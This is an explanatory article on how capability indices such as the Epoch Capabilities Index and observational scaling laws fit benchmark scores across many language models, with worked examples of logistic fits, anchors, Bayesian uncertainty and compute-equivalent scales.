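# Capability indices fitted across many benchmarks and language models

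## Benchmarks, saturation and scales of ability

A capability index is a number that summarises how well an AI system does across many tests. The systems here are language models, such as GPT-5 or Claude, which produce text, code or actions in answer to written instructions. The tests are benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage a language model gets right. Researchers build an index by fitting one statistical equation to a large table of benchmark scores. The fit places every language model on a common scale, and some fits place the benchmarks on it too.

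The scale is needed because a single benchmark separates language models only over a limited range of ability. Two weak models both score close to 0% on a hard test, and two strong ones both score close to 100% on an easy test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, points out that a benchmark is useful only for comparing models between these extremes, and that models improve too fast to stay there for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, would both score 0% on the advanced mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's far later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

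A benchmark is saturated when the best language models have similar scores near the top of its scale. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is among 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's statistical error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. That count is uncertain, though. The measure detects similar scores at any level, so it also counts a benchmark on which the leading models all score 30%. The error calculation also treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32, to keep very large tests from dominating. Using the real number of questions hardly changes the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same category.

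A benchmark's useful range can be narrower than 0% to 100%. Random guessing sets a floor of 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Faulty questions set a ceiling below 100%. For example, some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, have tests that reject correct solutions. Such faults are not rare. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that reviewers at Epoch AI had completed four new benchmark reviews, grading one benchmark Verified and three Flawed. The reviewers lacked the information to reach a verdict on four other benchmarks.

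A second obstacle is that two language models often share no benchmark. A score table with a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark is therefore mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 188 language models on 316 benchmarks and could fill 7.6% of the cells. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the sparsest rows and columns, 84 language models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells full. Developers report scores for newer language models on different benchmarks than they used for older models, so the scores that would show long-run progress most directly are often missing.

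Averaging the available scores does not solve this problem. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that an average changes with the mix of easy and hard questions, even when ability stays the same. They add that a rise from 98% to 100% may not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 52%.

### The logistic equation

Schools and examination boards met the same problem with pupils who had sat different exams. Item response theory, the branch of test statistics that grew up around it, estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a language model answers one question correctly is

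probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the language model, D the difficulty of the question and α its slope. The function 1/(1+exp(−x)) is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the chance is 50%. The slope governs how sharply the chance changes around that point.

A language model with capability 0 has a 12% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 1 and slope 2. At capability 1 the chance is 50%, at 1.5 it is 73%, at 2 it is 88% and at 3 it is 98%. Half a unit of extra capability raises the chance by 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve (from 1 to 1.5) and by about 3 near the top (from 2.5 to 3). A score near either end is therefore a poor measure of capability, because a wide range of capabilities would produce almost the same score.

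For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues add a third parameter, a floor c on the probability of a correct answer, and rescale the logistic curve to run from c to 1. With a floor of 25%, a language model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, instead of 50%. A fit without the floor would attribute the extra 12.5 percentage points to ability.

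Which parameters the equation needs depends on the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted several versions of the equation to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A version with one common slope for all questions fitted poorly, since the slopes differed by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit on one benchmark by a lenient statistical criterion and on none by a stricter one. But most of those benchmarks test whether a language model refuses a request, where guessing matters little, so the result does not justify leaving out the floor for a multiple-choice exam.

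The same study shows that question slopes can be unreliable when they are estimated from few test-takers. Human exams have thousands of test-takers, but for most purposes there are at most hundreds of language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and selected the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those questions kept on average only 28% of their slope in the other half. They kept 68% when the fit included a mild prior assumption that discouraged extreme values.

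### From one question to a whole benchmark

Item-level data, meaning the result for each question, do not exist in public for many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore put the average score on a benchmark where the probability used to stand:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The formula has the same form, but D and α now describe a collection of questions. D is the capability at which the fit expects a score of 50%. The slope, α, depends largely on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the score rises sharply once language models reach that level, but if they range from easy to very hard, it rises slowly. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, reports the same estimated difficulty for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. However, a language model must gain about 35 points of capability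 on Epoch's scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML therefore distinguishes language models over a wider range of capability and is worse at distinguishing models of similar capability.

Strictly, the expected score on a benchmark is the average of the curves for its questions, and an average of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, both of slope 2, with difficulties 0 and 4. A language model with capability 1 has an expected score of 44%, and one with capability 3 has an expected score of 56%. The two-unit difference in capability adds only 12 percentage points because both models will probably get the easy question right and the hard one wrong. The curve therefore flattens in the middle, which a single logistic curve cannot do. Real benchmarks have many more questions, which smooths the curve, but one with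 a block of easy tasks and a block of very hard ones could still distort the fit. Scores on the easy block would give little information about how much harder the other block is.

An average score also doesn't show how many questions it is based on. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both in the score table would double its weight in the fit, even though the split adds no new answers.

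### Linking

A toy example shows how a fit compares language models that took different tests. Model P scored 88% on test A, and model Q scored 50% on test B. We can't tell from these scores which model is better, because B may be much harder than A. A third model, R, took both tests and scored 73% on A and 12% on B.

For now, we assume that both tests have slope 1 and set the difficulty of A at 0. On the logistic curve, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above a test's difficulty, so R has capability 1. P's 88% on A puts it two units above A's difficulty, so P has capability 2. R's 12% on B puts it two units below B's difficulty, so B has difficulty 3. Q scored 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, which is 3. Q's capability is therefore one unit above P's, despite its lower score.

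The zero in this calculation was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. A fit therefore needs anchors, which are benchmarks or language models whose values are fixed by convention to set the zero and the unit.

The slope of test B was a guess, not a free choice in that sense, and the answer depends on it. If B has slope 2, R's score of 12% puts R only one unit below B's difficulty. B then has difficulty 2 and Q has capability 2, the same as P. R's two scores are not enough to determine B's slope, because only one of them is on B. Estimating both the slope and the difficulty of B requires scores on it from at least two language models whose capability is known from elsewhere. R might also be unusually bad at the subject of B, which would make B look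 harder than it is and Q look stronger. Scores from more language models that took both tests reduce both problems. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out any language model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their table still had only 1,324 scores for 179 language models and 38 benchmarks, so about a fifth of its cells were filled.

### Principal components and low rank

Another way into a score table starts from patterns among the columns. The following table is invented.

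| Language model | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 85 | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| T | 60 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| U | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| V | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 50 | 30 |

Principal component analysis subtracts the average of each column, then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the language models differ most. This sum is the first principal component. Here it gives all four benchmarks equal weight, so it amounts to general strength: S has +2, T +1, U −1 and V −2, with each unit worth 10 points on every benchmark. It accounts for 80% of the variation in the table. The second principal component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. It adds the coding scores and subtracts the maths scores. S has +1, T −2, U +2 and V −1 on this component, and each unit adds 5 points in coding and removes 5 in maths.

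Two numbers per language model now reproduce all 16 scores. T's score on Maths 2, for example, is the average of 30 plus 10 for general strength and 10 for the lean towards maths, which gives 50. A table is low-rank if a few numbers per language model reproduce it well, and this one has rank two. Low rank makes it possible to predict missing scores. If a new language model scores 75 on Coding 1 and 55 on Maths 1, both its numbers must be +1, so its predicted scores are 55 on Coding 2 and 35 on Maths 2.

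Real tables only approximate this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores in their table and tried to recover them with fits of different rank; the error was smallest at rank two. They also found that two components accounted for more than 90% of the variation in blocks of the table without gaps. This is weaker evidence than the recovery of hidden scores because the blocks were small. One had 42 language models but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six language models. Blocks that small have few components in total, so two can more easily account for most of the variation.

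### Two families of fit

Sums like the ones above would predict a score over 100% for a strong enough language model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoid this by first converting each percentage score s to log(s/(100−s)), which stretches out both ends of the scale. The same conversion turns the logistic equation into α(C − D), which is capability times slope, minus a constant for each benchmark. A logistic fit with one capability per language model is thus a rank-one fit to the converted scores, plus a column of constants.

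The two families of fit treat those constants differently. One family, whose leading example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, turns them into difficulties on the same scale as capability, which shows how far a benchmark lies beyond the best language model. The other, which includes observational scaling laws, estimates a few abilities for each language model and uses them to predict scores on a chosen benchmark. These fits can predict well without placing the benchmark on a scale of difficulty.

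A difficulty scale requires more of the data. In the invented table, T scores higher on Maths 1 than on Coding 1, and U does the reverse, so neither benchmark can be called harder for language models in general. A fit with a single capability will still rank the two by difficulty, and the ranking will depend on how many language models like T and how many like U the table contains.

The usefulness of these fits therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the estimated difficulties stay about the same when someone adds language models, drops benchmarks or changes the equation. The second is whether a curve that matches today's scores justifies any conclusion about tasks harder than those that language models now do well. "Harder" can mean three things here, and success with one kind of harder task is weak evidence of success with the others.

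The smallest extrapolation is predicting a stronger language model's scores on benchmarks where current models already score in the middle range. Existing data give fairly good estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty and slope. The upper part of the curve, including the height of the ceiling, is still uncertain, as is whether the new model has the same balance of strengths as earlier ones.

Extrapolating to a benchmark on which every language model now scores near zero is riskier, because the benchmark's difficulty is itself uncertain. A score of 1% puts a language model 4.6 units below the difficulty if the slope is 1, but 2.3 units below if the slope is 2, and scores near zero give little evidence about which slope is right. On a 50-question test, one lucky answer raises a score from 0% to 2%. A score of exactly 0% is consistent with any sufficiently high difficulty. Ho and colleagues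 suspected that their estimates for the hardest benchmarks were somewhat too high for this reason.

If no language model has been scored on a task, the equation has no difficulty or slope to use for it. Any forecast of performance on that task must therefore rely on a relationship between performance and some other measure, such as how long people take to do the same work. That relationship can be tested only with scores on the new tasks, not by refitting the existing score table.

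## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the benchmark form of the logistic equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A language model's value on the index is its capability, C. Until November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes with the method of Ho and colleagues, which finds the single set of values that best fits the observed scores. The current method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope.

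Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. The code is public.

### The scores that go in

The scores come from Epoch's benchmarking database. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, using the same set-up for every language model. Ho and colleagues' table lists FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) among these. Other scores come from leaderboards and developers' reports, where the set-up often differs between models. For example, one model may have had a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and returns their results.

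According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also includes some older benchmarks, because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise. Scores must run from 0 to 1, which rules out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena that rate language models by their wins and losses against each other. By mid-2026 the index used 41 benchmarks.

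For most benchmarks, the score is the share of correct answers. For DeepResearch Bench, where language models write research reports, Ho and colleagues instead used the accuracy of the citations. For GeoBench, where models identify the location of a photo, they used the share of photos matched to the correct country. A stricter measure, such as distance from the exact spot, would have given the same photos a higher difficulty. A benchmark's estimated difficulty therefore depends on both its tasks and how they are scored.

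When a language model had several scores on the same benchmark, for instance with and without worked examples in the prompt, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This favours language models that were tested often, since the best of five noisy results is usually higher than a single result, and the equation has no term for the number of attempts. They left out systems built around a language model for one particular benchmark, such as the many agents for SWE-bench Verified. Some entries in their list of capabilities, such as "o3-high" and "Claude Opus 4 (16K thinking)", specify how much reasoning the language model was allowed, so those capabilities describe a language model at one setting.

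Developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch's own evaluations and independent leaderboards reduce the resulting bias because they also report unflattering results. They help less when a developer has trained a language model to do well on the benchmarks themselves, in which case Epoch AI says the index overestimates the model's capability. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

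The fit estimated 255 numbers from the 1,324 scores in the original table, with one capability for each of 179 language models and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. That is about five scores per estimated number and about seven per language model.

### Least squares with a penalty

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a language model as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable language models score badly on it. This circularity is not a problem as long as the fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting with 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If the equation held exactly, the model's capability at this setting would lie above the difficulty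 of OTIS Mock AIME and below that of FrontierMath. Other language models' scores on the same two benchmarks help narrow down the distances between these values.

Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, which makes every expected score 50%. If a language model actually scored 90% on a benchmark, the error is 0.4, and they add its square, 0.16, to a running total. A standard optimisation routine then adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together in small steps, each of which lowers the total, until no step lowers it further. This takes a few seconds.

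The total also contains a penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full formula from the earlier version of the index. With M language models and B benchmarks, the routine minimises

sum of (expected score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × sum of all C², D² and α²

For the original table, the factor in front of the second sum is about 0.0004. A capability two units from zero therefore adds 0.0016, as much as missing a single score by 4 percentage points. That is too little to matter for a language model with a dozen informative scores. The penalty matters more for a benchmark on which every model scores close to zero, because without it the benchmark's difficulty could rise a long way with hardly any change in the misses.

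Ho and colleagues compared the expected scores with the actual ones. On average, the fit accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The routine used these same scores to choose its numbers, so the percentages measure how well one capability per language model summarises the table, not how well the fit predicts new scores.

### How anchors set the zero and the unit

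The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by a slope, so the benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two fixed points are enough to convert any value from the scale used by Ho and colleagues. They put the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 0.84 higher. That gap becomes 20 points, so one unit on their scale equals about 23.8 points. GPT-4 is then at 125, OpenAI's o3, originally at 2.51, is at about 147, and WinoGrande's difficulty is 87. A slope of 1 per unit becomes 0.042 per point, and every expected score stays the same.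 The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI set the upper anchor at launch to GPT-5 with medium reasoning, for which Ho and colleagues list no separate value.

In the least-squares version, moving the zero or changing the unit doesn't affect the prediction errors, but it changes the sum of squares in the penalty. A different anchor benchmark could therefore have shifted the estimates slightly, mostly where scores were scarce.

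### Why Epoch changed the method

A least-squares fit gives one best value for each number but does not directly measure its uncertainty. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by moving a capability away from its best value until the total error had grown by 5%. The bars show which estimates the scores constrain tightly, but 5% is a convention, and the bars do not correspond to any stated probability. Later versions of the index included 90% intervals. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1-mini a value of 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

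According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026), that method was replaced in November because the new one gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between language models.

The Bayesian fit generates thousands of complete sets of values, each with a capability for every language model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. The probability that one language model is more capable than another is the share of sets in which its capability is higher. Intervals alone are not enough for this comparison, because the errors in two models' values can be related. For example, two language models may get their high values mainly from the same hard benchmark. If that benchmark is easier than the fit estimated, both values are too high, but the gap between them may be about right. Their intervals can therefore overlap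 widely even though one is almost certainly ahead.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, that GPT-6 Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method changed the values for language models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

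### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the scores. It then gives more weight to combinations of values that make the observed scores likely. The result is a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the mean of each capability's distribution as the index value, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or the computing power used in training.

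To say how likely a score is, the fit needs a description of how real scores scatter around expected ones. Epoch uses the beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1. If μ is the expected score and σ the noise of the benchmark, then

score ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), where φ = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

and the standard deviation, the typical distance between a real score and the expected one, is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). With σ = 0.1, φ is 24. A language model with an expected score of 50% will typically miss it by 10 percentage points. At an expected score of 90% the typical miss is 6 points, and at 98% it is about 3.

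Least squares treats a 5-point miss the same at every score. In the Bayesian fit, with the same σ, that miss is half a standard deviation at 50% and nearly two at 98%. The heavier penalty near 100% is sensible for a test without errors, but it causes problems when faulty questions cap scores at, say, 95%. The equation has no ceiling below 100%, so the fit has to account for the shortfall by lowering the capability, flattening the slope or raising the noise.

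Each benchmark has its own σ. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, a score on one with σ = 0.05 carries roughly four times the weight of a score on one with σ = 0.1. The least-squares version did not weight scores this way, so an erratic benchmark could affect a capability estimate as much as a consistent one.

**Priors.** Capability and difficulty have uniform priors from −50 to 50. The typical slope on this raw scale is 1, so a capability 10 units above a benchmark's difficulty gives an expected score above 99.99%, and the limits should rarely matter. Slopes have a more informative prior. The fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes vary, starting from a guess that about two thirds of them lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical slope. A benchmark with few scores then gets a slope near the typical one unless its scores clearly support a different value. The noise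 has the same kind of prior, centred on 0.1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that estimates of question slopes were much more reliable with a mild prior, which is a reason to expect some benefit here too.

Difficulty is not similarly constrained, because a flat prior does not pull every difficulty towards zero as the old penalty did. If a benchmark has only scores near zero, a wide range of high difficulties is consistent with them, and the interval should reflect that.

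A language model is included in the fit only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues required four scores of any size, and the FAQ still gives that looser minimum. The stricter rule excludes a language model whose only scores are from ten saturated benchmarks, because those scores would show only that its capability is high. The fit uses all of a qualifying language model's scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

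The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. The cut-off is a matter of convenience, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the results depend on it.

Epoch estimates the distributions with a sampling program because no formula gives them directly. The program moves through the possible combinations of values and visits each region in proportion to its plausibility. Epoch runs it four times, normally keeps 1,000 sets of values from each run, and checks that the four runs agree. Sampling is slowed by strong correlations between capability, difficulty and slope, which arise because, for example, a higher difficulty for a benchmark can be almost offset by higher capabilities for the language models tested on it. Epoch therefore does a short pilot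 run to estimate the correlations and uses them to guide the main runs. Without the pilot, each run needs about 12,000 sets of values, but the results are the same.

The fit temporarily sets the scale's zero and unit by requiring the benchmark difficulties to add up to 0 and the slopes to multiply to 1. Epoch then rescales each set of fitted values separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors therefore have no uncertainty interval. The other models' intervals include the anchors' uncertainty because they describe positions relative to the anchors.

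This matters most far from the anchors. For example, a language model at 174 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the raw gap between the two anchors is 10% wider than usual in one set of values, but the raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to this model is unchanged, the conversion shrinks the 44 points to 40. The model then lands at 170, even though none of its own scores has changed.

### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

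Epoch illustrates the role of the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope per point | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the equation. An expected score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which requires α(C − D) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A score of 20% requires −1.39. The values of C that produce these two scores therefore differ by 2.77 divided by the slope α. That difference is 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI.

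The same calculation can convert a benchmark score into an implied capability. Taken alone, a score of 70% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 149, and 70% on WeirdML implies 156. In the middle of the score range, an error of 5 percentage points shifts the implied capability by about 1 point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML.

ARC-AGI is no longer more precise than WeirdML for much stronger language models. At a capability of 174, the expected scores are 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. Five more points of capability would add less than 0.2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and almost 3 on WeirdML. Neither expected score is between 10% and 90%, so neither benchmark would help such a language model qualify for the index. A new language model at that level needs results on four benchmarks that are harder or have flatter slopes.

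### Current values and what they mean

On 11 November 2026 the highest value was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. In September, Barry and Lee (2026) had reported values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra's value rose by three points in two months, during which Epoch changed its method. Epoch also refits the whole table as new scores arrive, which can change a language model's value even when its own scores stay the same. A value should therefore carry a date, and a gap of one or two points between values from different months may mean nothing.

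Epoch compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability useful across many tasks. A specialised language model can excel in its own field and still have a low index value. Partly for this reason, Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

A value of 174 has no meaning by itself, so Ho and colleagues suggest measuring differences in familiar steps, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That jump is 1.05 units on their scale, and o1-mini at its high setting scores 2.16, about halfway between the two models. They note that this approach is limited because people's impressions of language models are vague, and knowing that a future model will be two jumps ahead is not enough to predict which tasks it will be able to do.

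Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. In the equation, a ten-point rise on a given benchmark multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever it begins, about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. But this equality comes from the choice of a logistic curve. One could stretch the upper part of the scale and bend every benchmark's curve to match, which would change the distances between scores without changing any expected benchmark score or the ranking of language models and benchmarks. The scores therefore support rankings more directly than claims about the size of a gain, which require some reason to prefer the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues chose it largely for simplicity, and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape as computing power grows and as time passes.

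### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic runs a version of the index on its own data. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 document on that language model's capabilities and risks, described this version as an "internal fork of ECI" (Anthropic, 2026). A fork is a modified copy of a program. A day after publication, Anthropic revised the wording to distinguish its version from Epoch's public one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card published that November, includes a section on the internal version, often shortened to AECI.

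Anthropic applies Epoch's method to a different score table. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the April card, the table covers about 300 language models and hundreds of benchmarks, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, adds that most of the language models come from Epoch's public data. The table therefore consists largely of two blocks with few scores connecting them, so the internal values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

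Only the few language models with scores in both blocks link the internal benchmarks to the common scale. If those models happen to be better at the public benchmarks than at the internal ones, the fit will overestimate the difficulty of the internal benchmarks as a group. A new language model that does well on the internal benchmarks will then get too high a value, and adding more internal benchmarks will not correct the error. Most of the benchmarks also had a difficulty below Claude Mythos Preview's capability level, which made its value more uncertain.

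The first release also used the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an anchor. Anthropic released two language models under that name, in June and October 2024. Epoch sets the June version at 130, but Anthropic had set the October version there, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with Epoch. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Ho and colleagues put the October version at 1.97, which is 0.16 above the June one. On those estimates, if GPT-5 stayed at 150, the 20 points between the anchors covered 0.68 units on their scale instead of 0.84, so every gap grew by about 24%. A language model that belonged at 170 would have appeared at about 175, and one that belonged at 120 at about 113.

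## Observational scaling laws: predicting scores from a few shared abilities

Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each language model one capability, observational scaling laws describe a model by a few abilities. They estimate these abilities from the model's scores on some benchmarks and use them to predict its score on another task. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

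An ordinary scaling law predicts a language model's performance from its training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). To fit one, a laboratory trains models of different sizes with the same recipe. Few researchers can afford this, and a published family usually has only three to five sizes. Llama 2, for example, has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues instead pooled about 100 published models from many families. They call their laws observational because they trained no models themselves.

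Pooling model families is difficult because some score much higher than others for the same compute. BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Phi-2, a small language model trained on synthetic text, took a seventeenth of that compute and scores 58%, so a single curve from compute to score can't pass near both models.

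### Two linked equations

Ruan and colleagues split the path from compute to score in two. The first equation says that, within a family, each ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν for each ability. A family with better training data might have a higher ν, for example, and so reach the same ability with less compute. The second equation turns abilities into an expected score on a task through the logistic curve:

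expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the language model's three abilities. The weights β and the constant a are specific to the task and the same for every family, so one fit can include all the language models. This includes those with secret training budgets, such as GPT-4, because the second equation doesn't contain compute. For a single family, substituting the first equation into the second gives an ordinary scaling law, with a logistic curve in log compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which compares this method with others on held-out tasks, also describes it as an earlier logistic law with abilities in place of scale.

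The first equation fit the most important ability well, with log compute accounting for more than 90% of its variation within model families. The straight-line relationship was weaker for the other two abilities.

### From a score table to a prediction

The main score table covered 77 language models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. All 77 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Ruan and colleagues took scores from leaderboards with uniform test conditions and ran missing evaluations themselves, so less than 1% of the cells were empty, a far smaller share than in Epoch's table.

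They filled in each missing score with the benchmark's average, computed the first principal component, replaced the filled-in scores with those this component predicted, and repeated the last two steps until the scores settled. Then they extracted the principal components that serve as abilities. The first accounts for almost 80% of the variation between language models, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. The 97% applies to these eight benchmarks and is weak evidence about abilities that none of them tests.

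The last step is to fit the weights and the constant to scores on the new task. Ruan and colleagues used only weaker language models to do this, to fill in missing scores and to compute the components. They then predicted the stronger models' scores. They usually set the cutoff at the training compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing.

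One of their tasks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains eight solved examples that spell out their reasoning, which leads the language model to write out its own steps before answering. GSM8K was one of the eight original benchmarks, so they removed it from the score table for this test. Each ability is itself a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the fit reduces to one weight per benchmark. For Llama-2-70B, which took ten times the cutoff compute, the calculation is:

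| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.698 | 5.03 | 3.51 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 0.673 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.873 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.449 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd (pronouns in several languages) | 0.825 | −2.39 | −1.97 |
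| HumanEval (programming) | 0.299 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
| Constant | | | −4.77 |
| Total, x (before rounding) | | | 0.42 |

The logistic curve turns 0.42 into a predicted score of 60%. For Llama-2-7B, the same weights give 16%.

This prediction starts from Llama-2-70B's own results on seven benchmarks, so nobody could have made it before that language model existed. The extrapolation runs from weaker language models to a stronger one whose scores on other benchmarks are already known. Ruan and colleagues added a clarification on this point to their paper in July 2024.

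The weights are also poor guides to what a task requires. XWinograd, a multilingual test of pronouns, has a negative weight here, but knowing more languages presumably doesn't make a language model worse at arithmetic. Benchmark scores rise and fall together, so a negative weight on one can offset a large positive weight on another. The fit for three-digit subtraction is stranger because XWinograd has a weight of 34.27, so scoring three percentage points higher on it would nearly triple the predicted odds of a correct subtraction. Such a fit can still predict well for language models with the usual mix of strengths, but it could be very inaccurate for one that is unusually good or bad at XWinograd.

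### Compute-equivalent scales

To show their results on a single axis, Ruan and colleagues express x as an amount of compute. They ask how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to do as well on the task. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, a straight line through the Llama 2 models gives

x = 2.04 × log₁₀(equivalent compute) − 5.53

with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Solving for the equivalent compute gives these values:

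| Language model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9% | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 60% | 8.2 × 10²³ |
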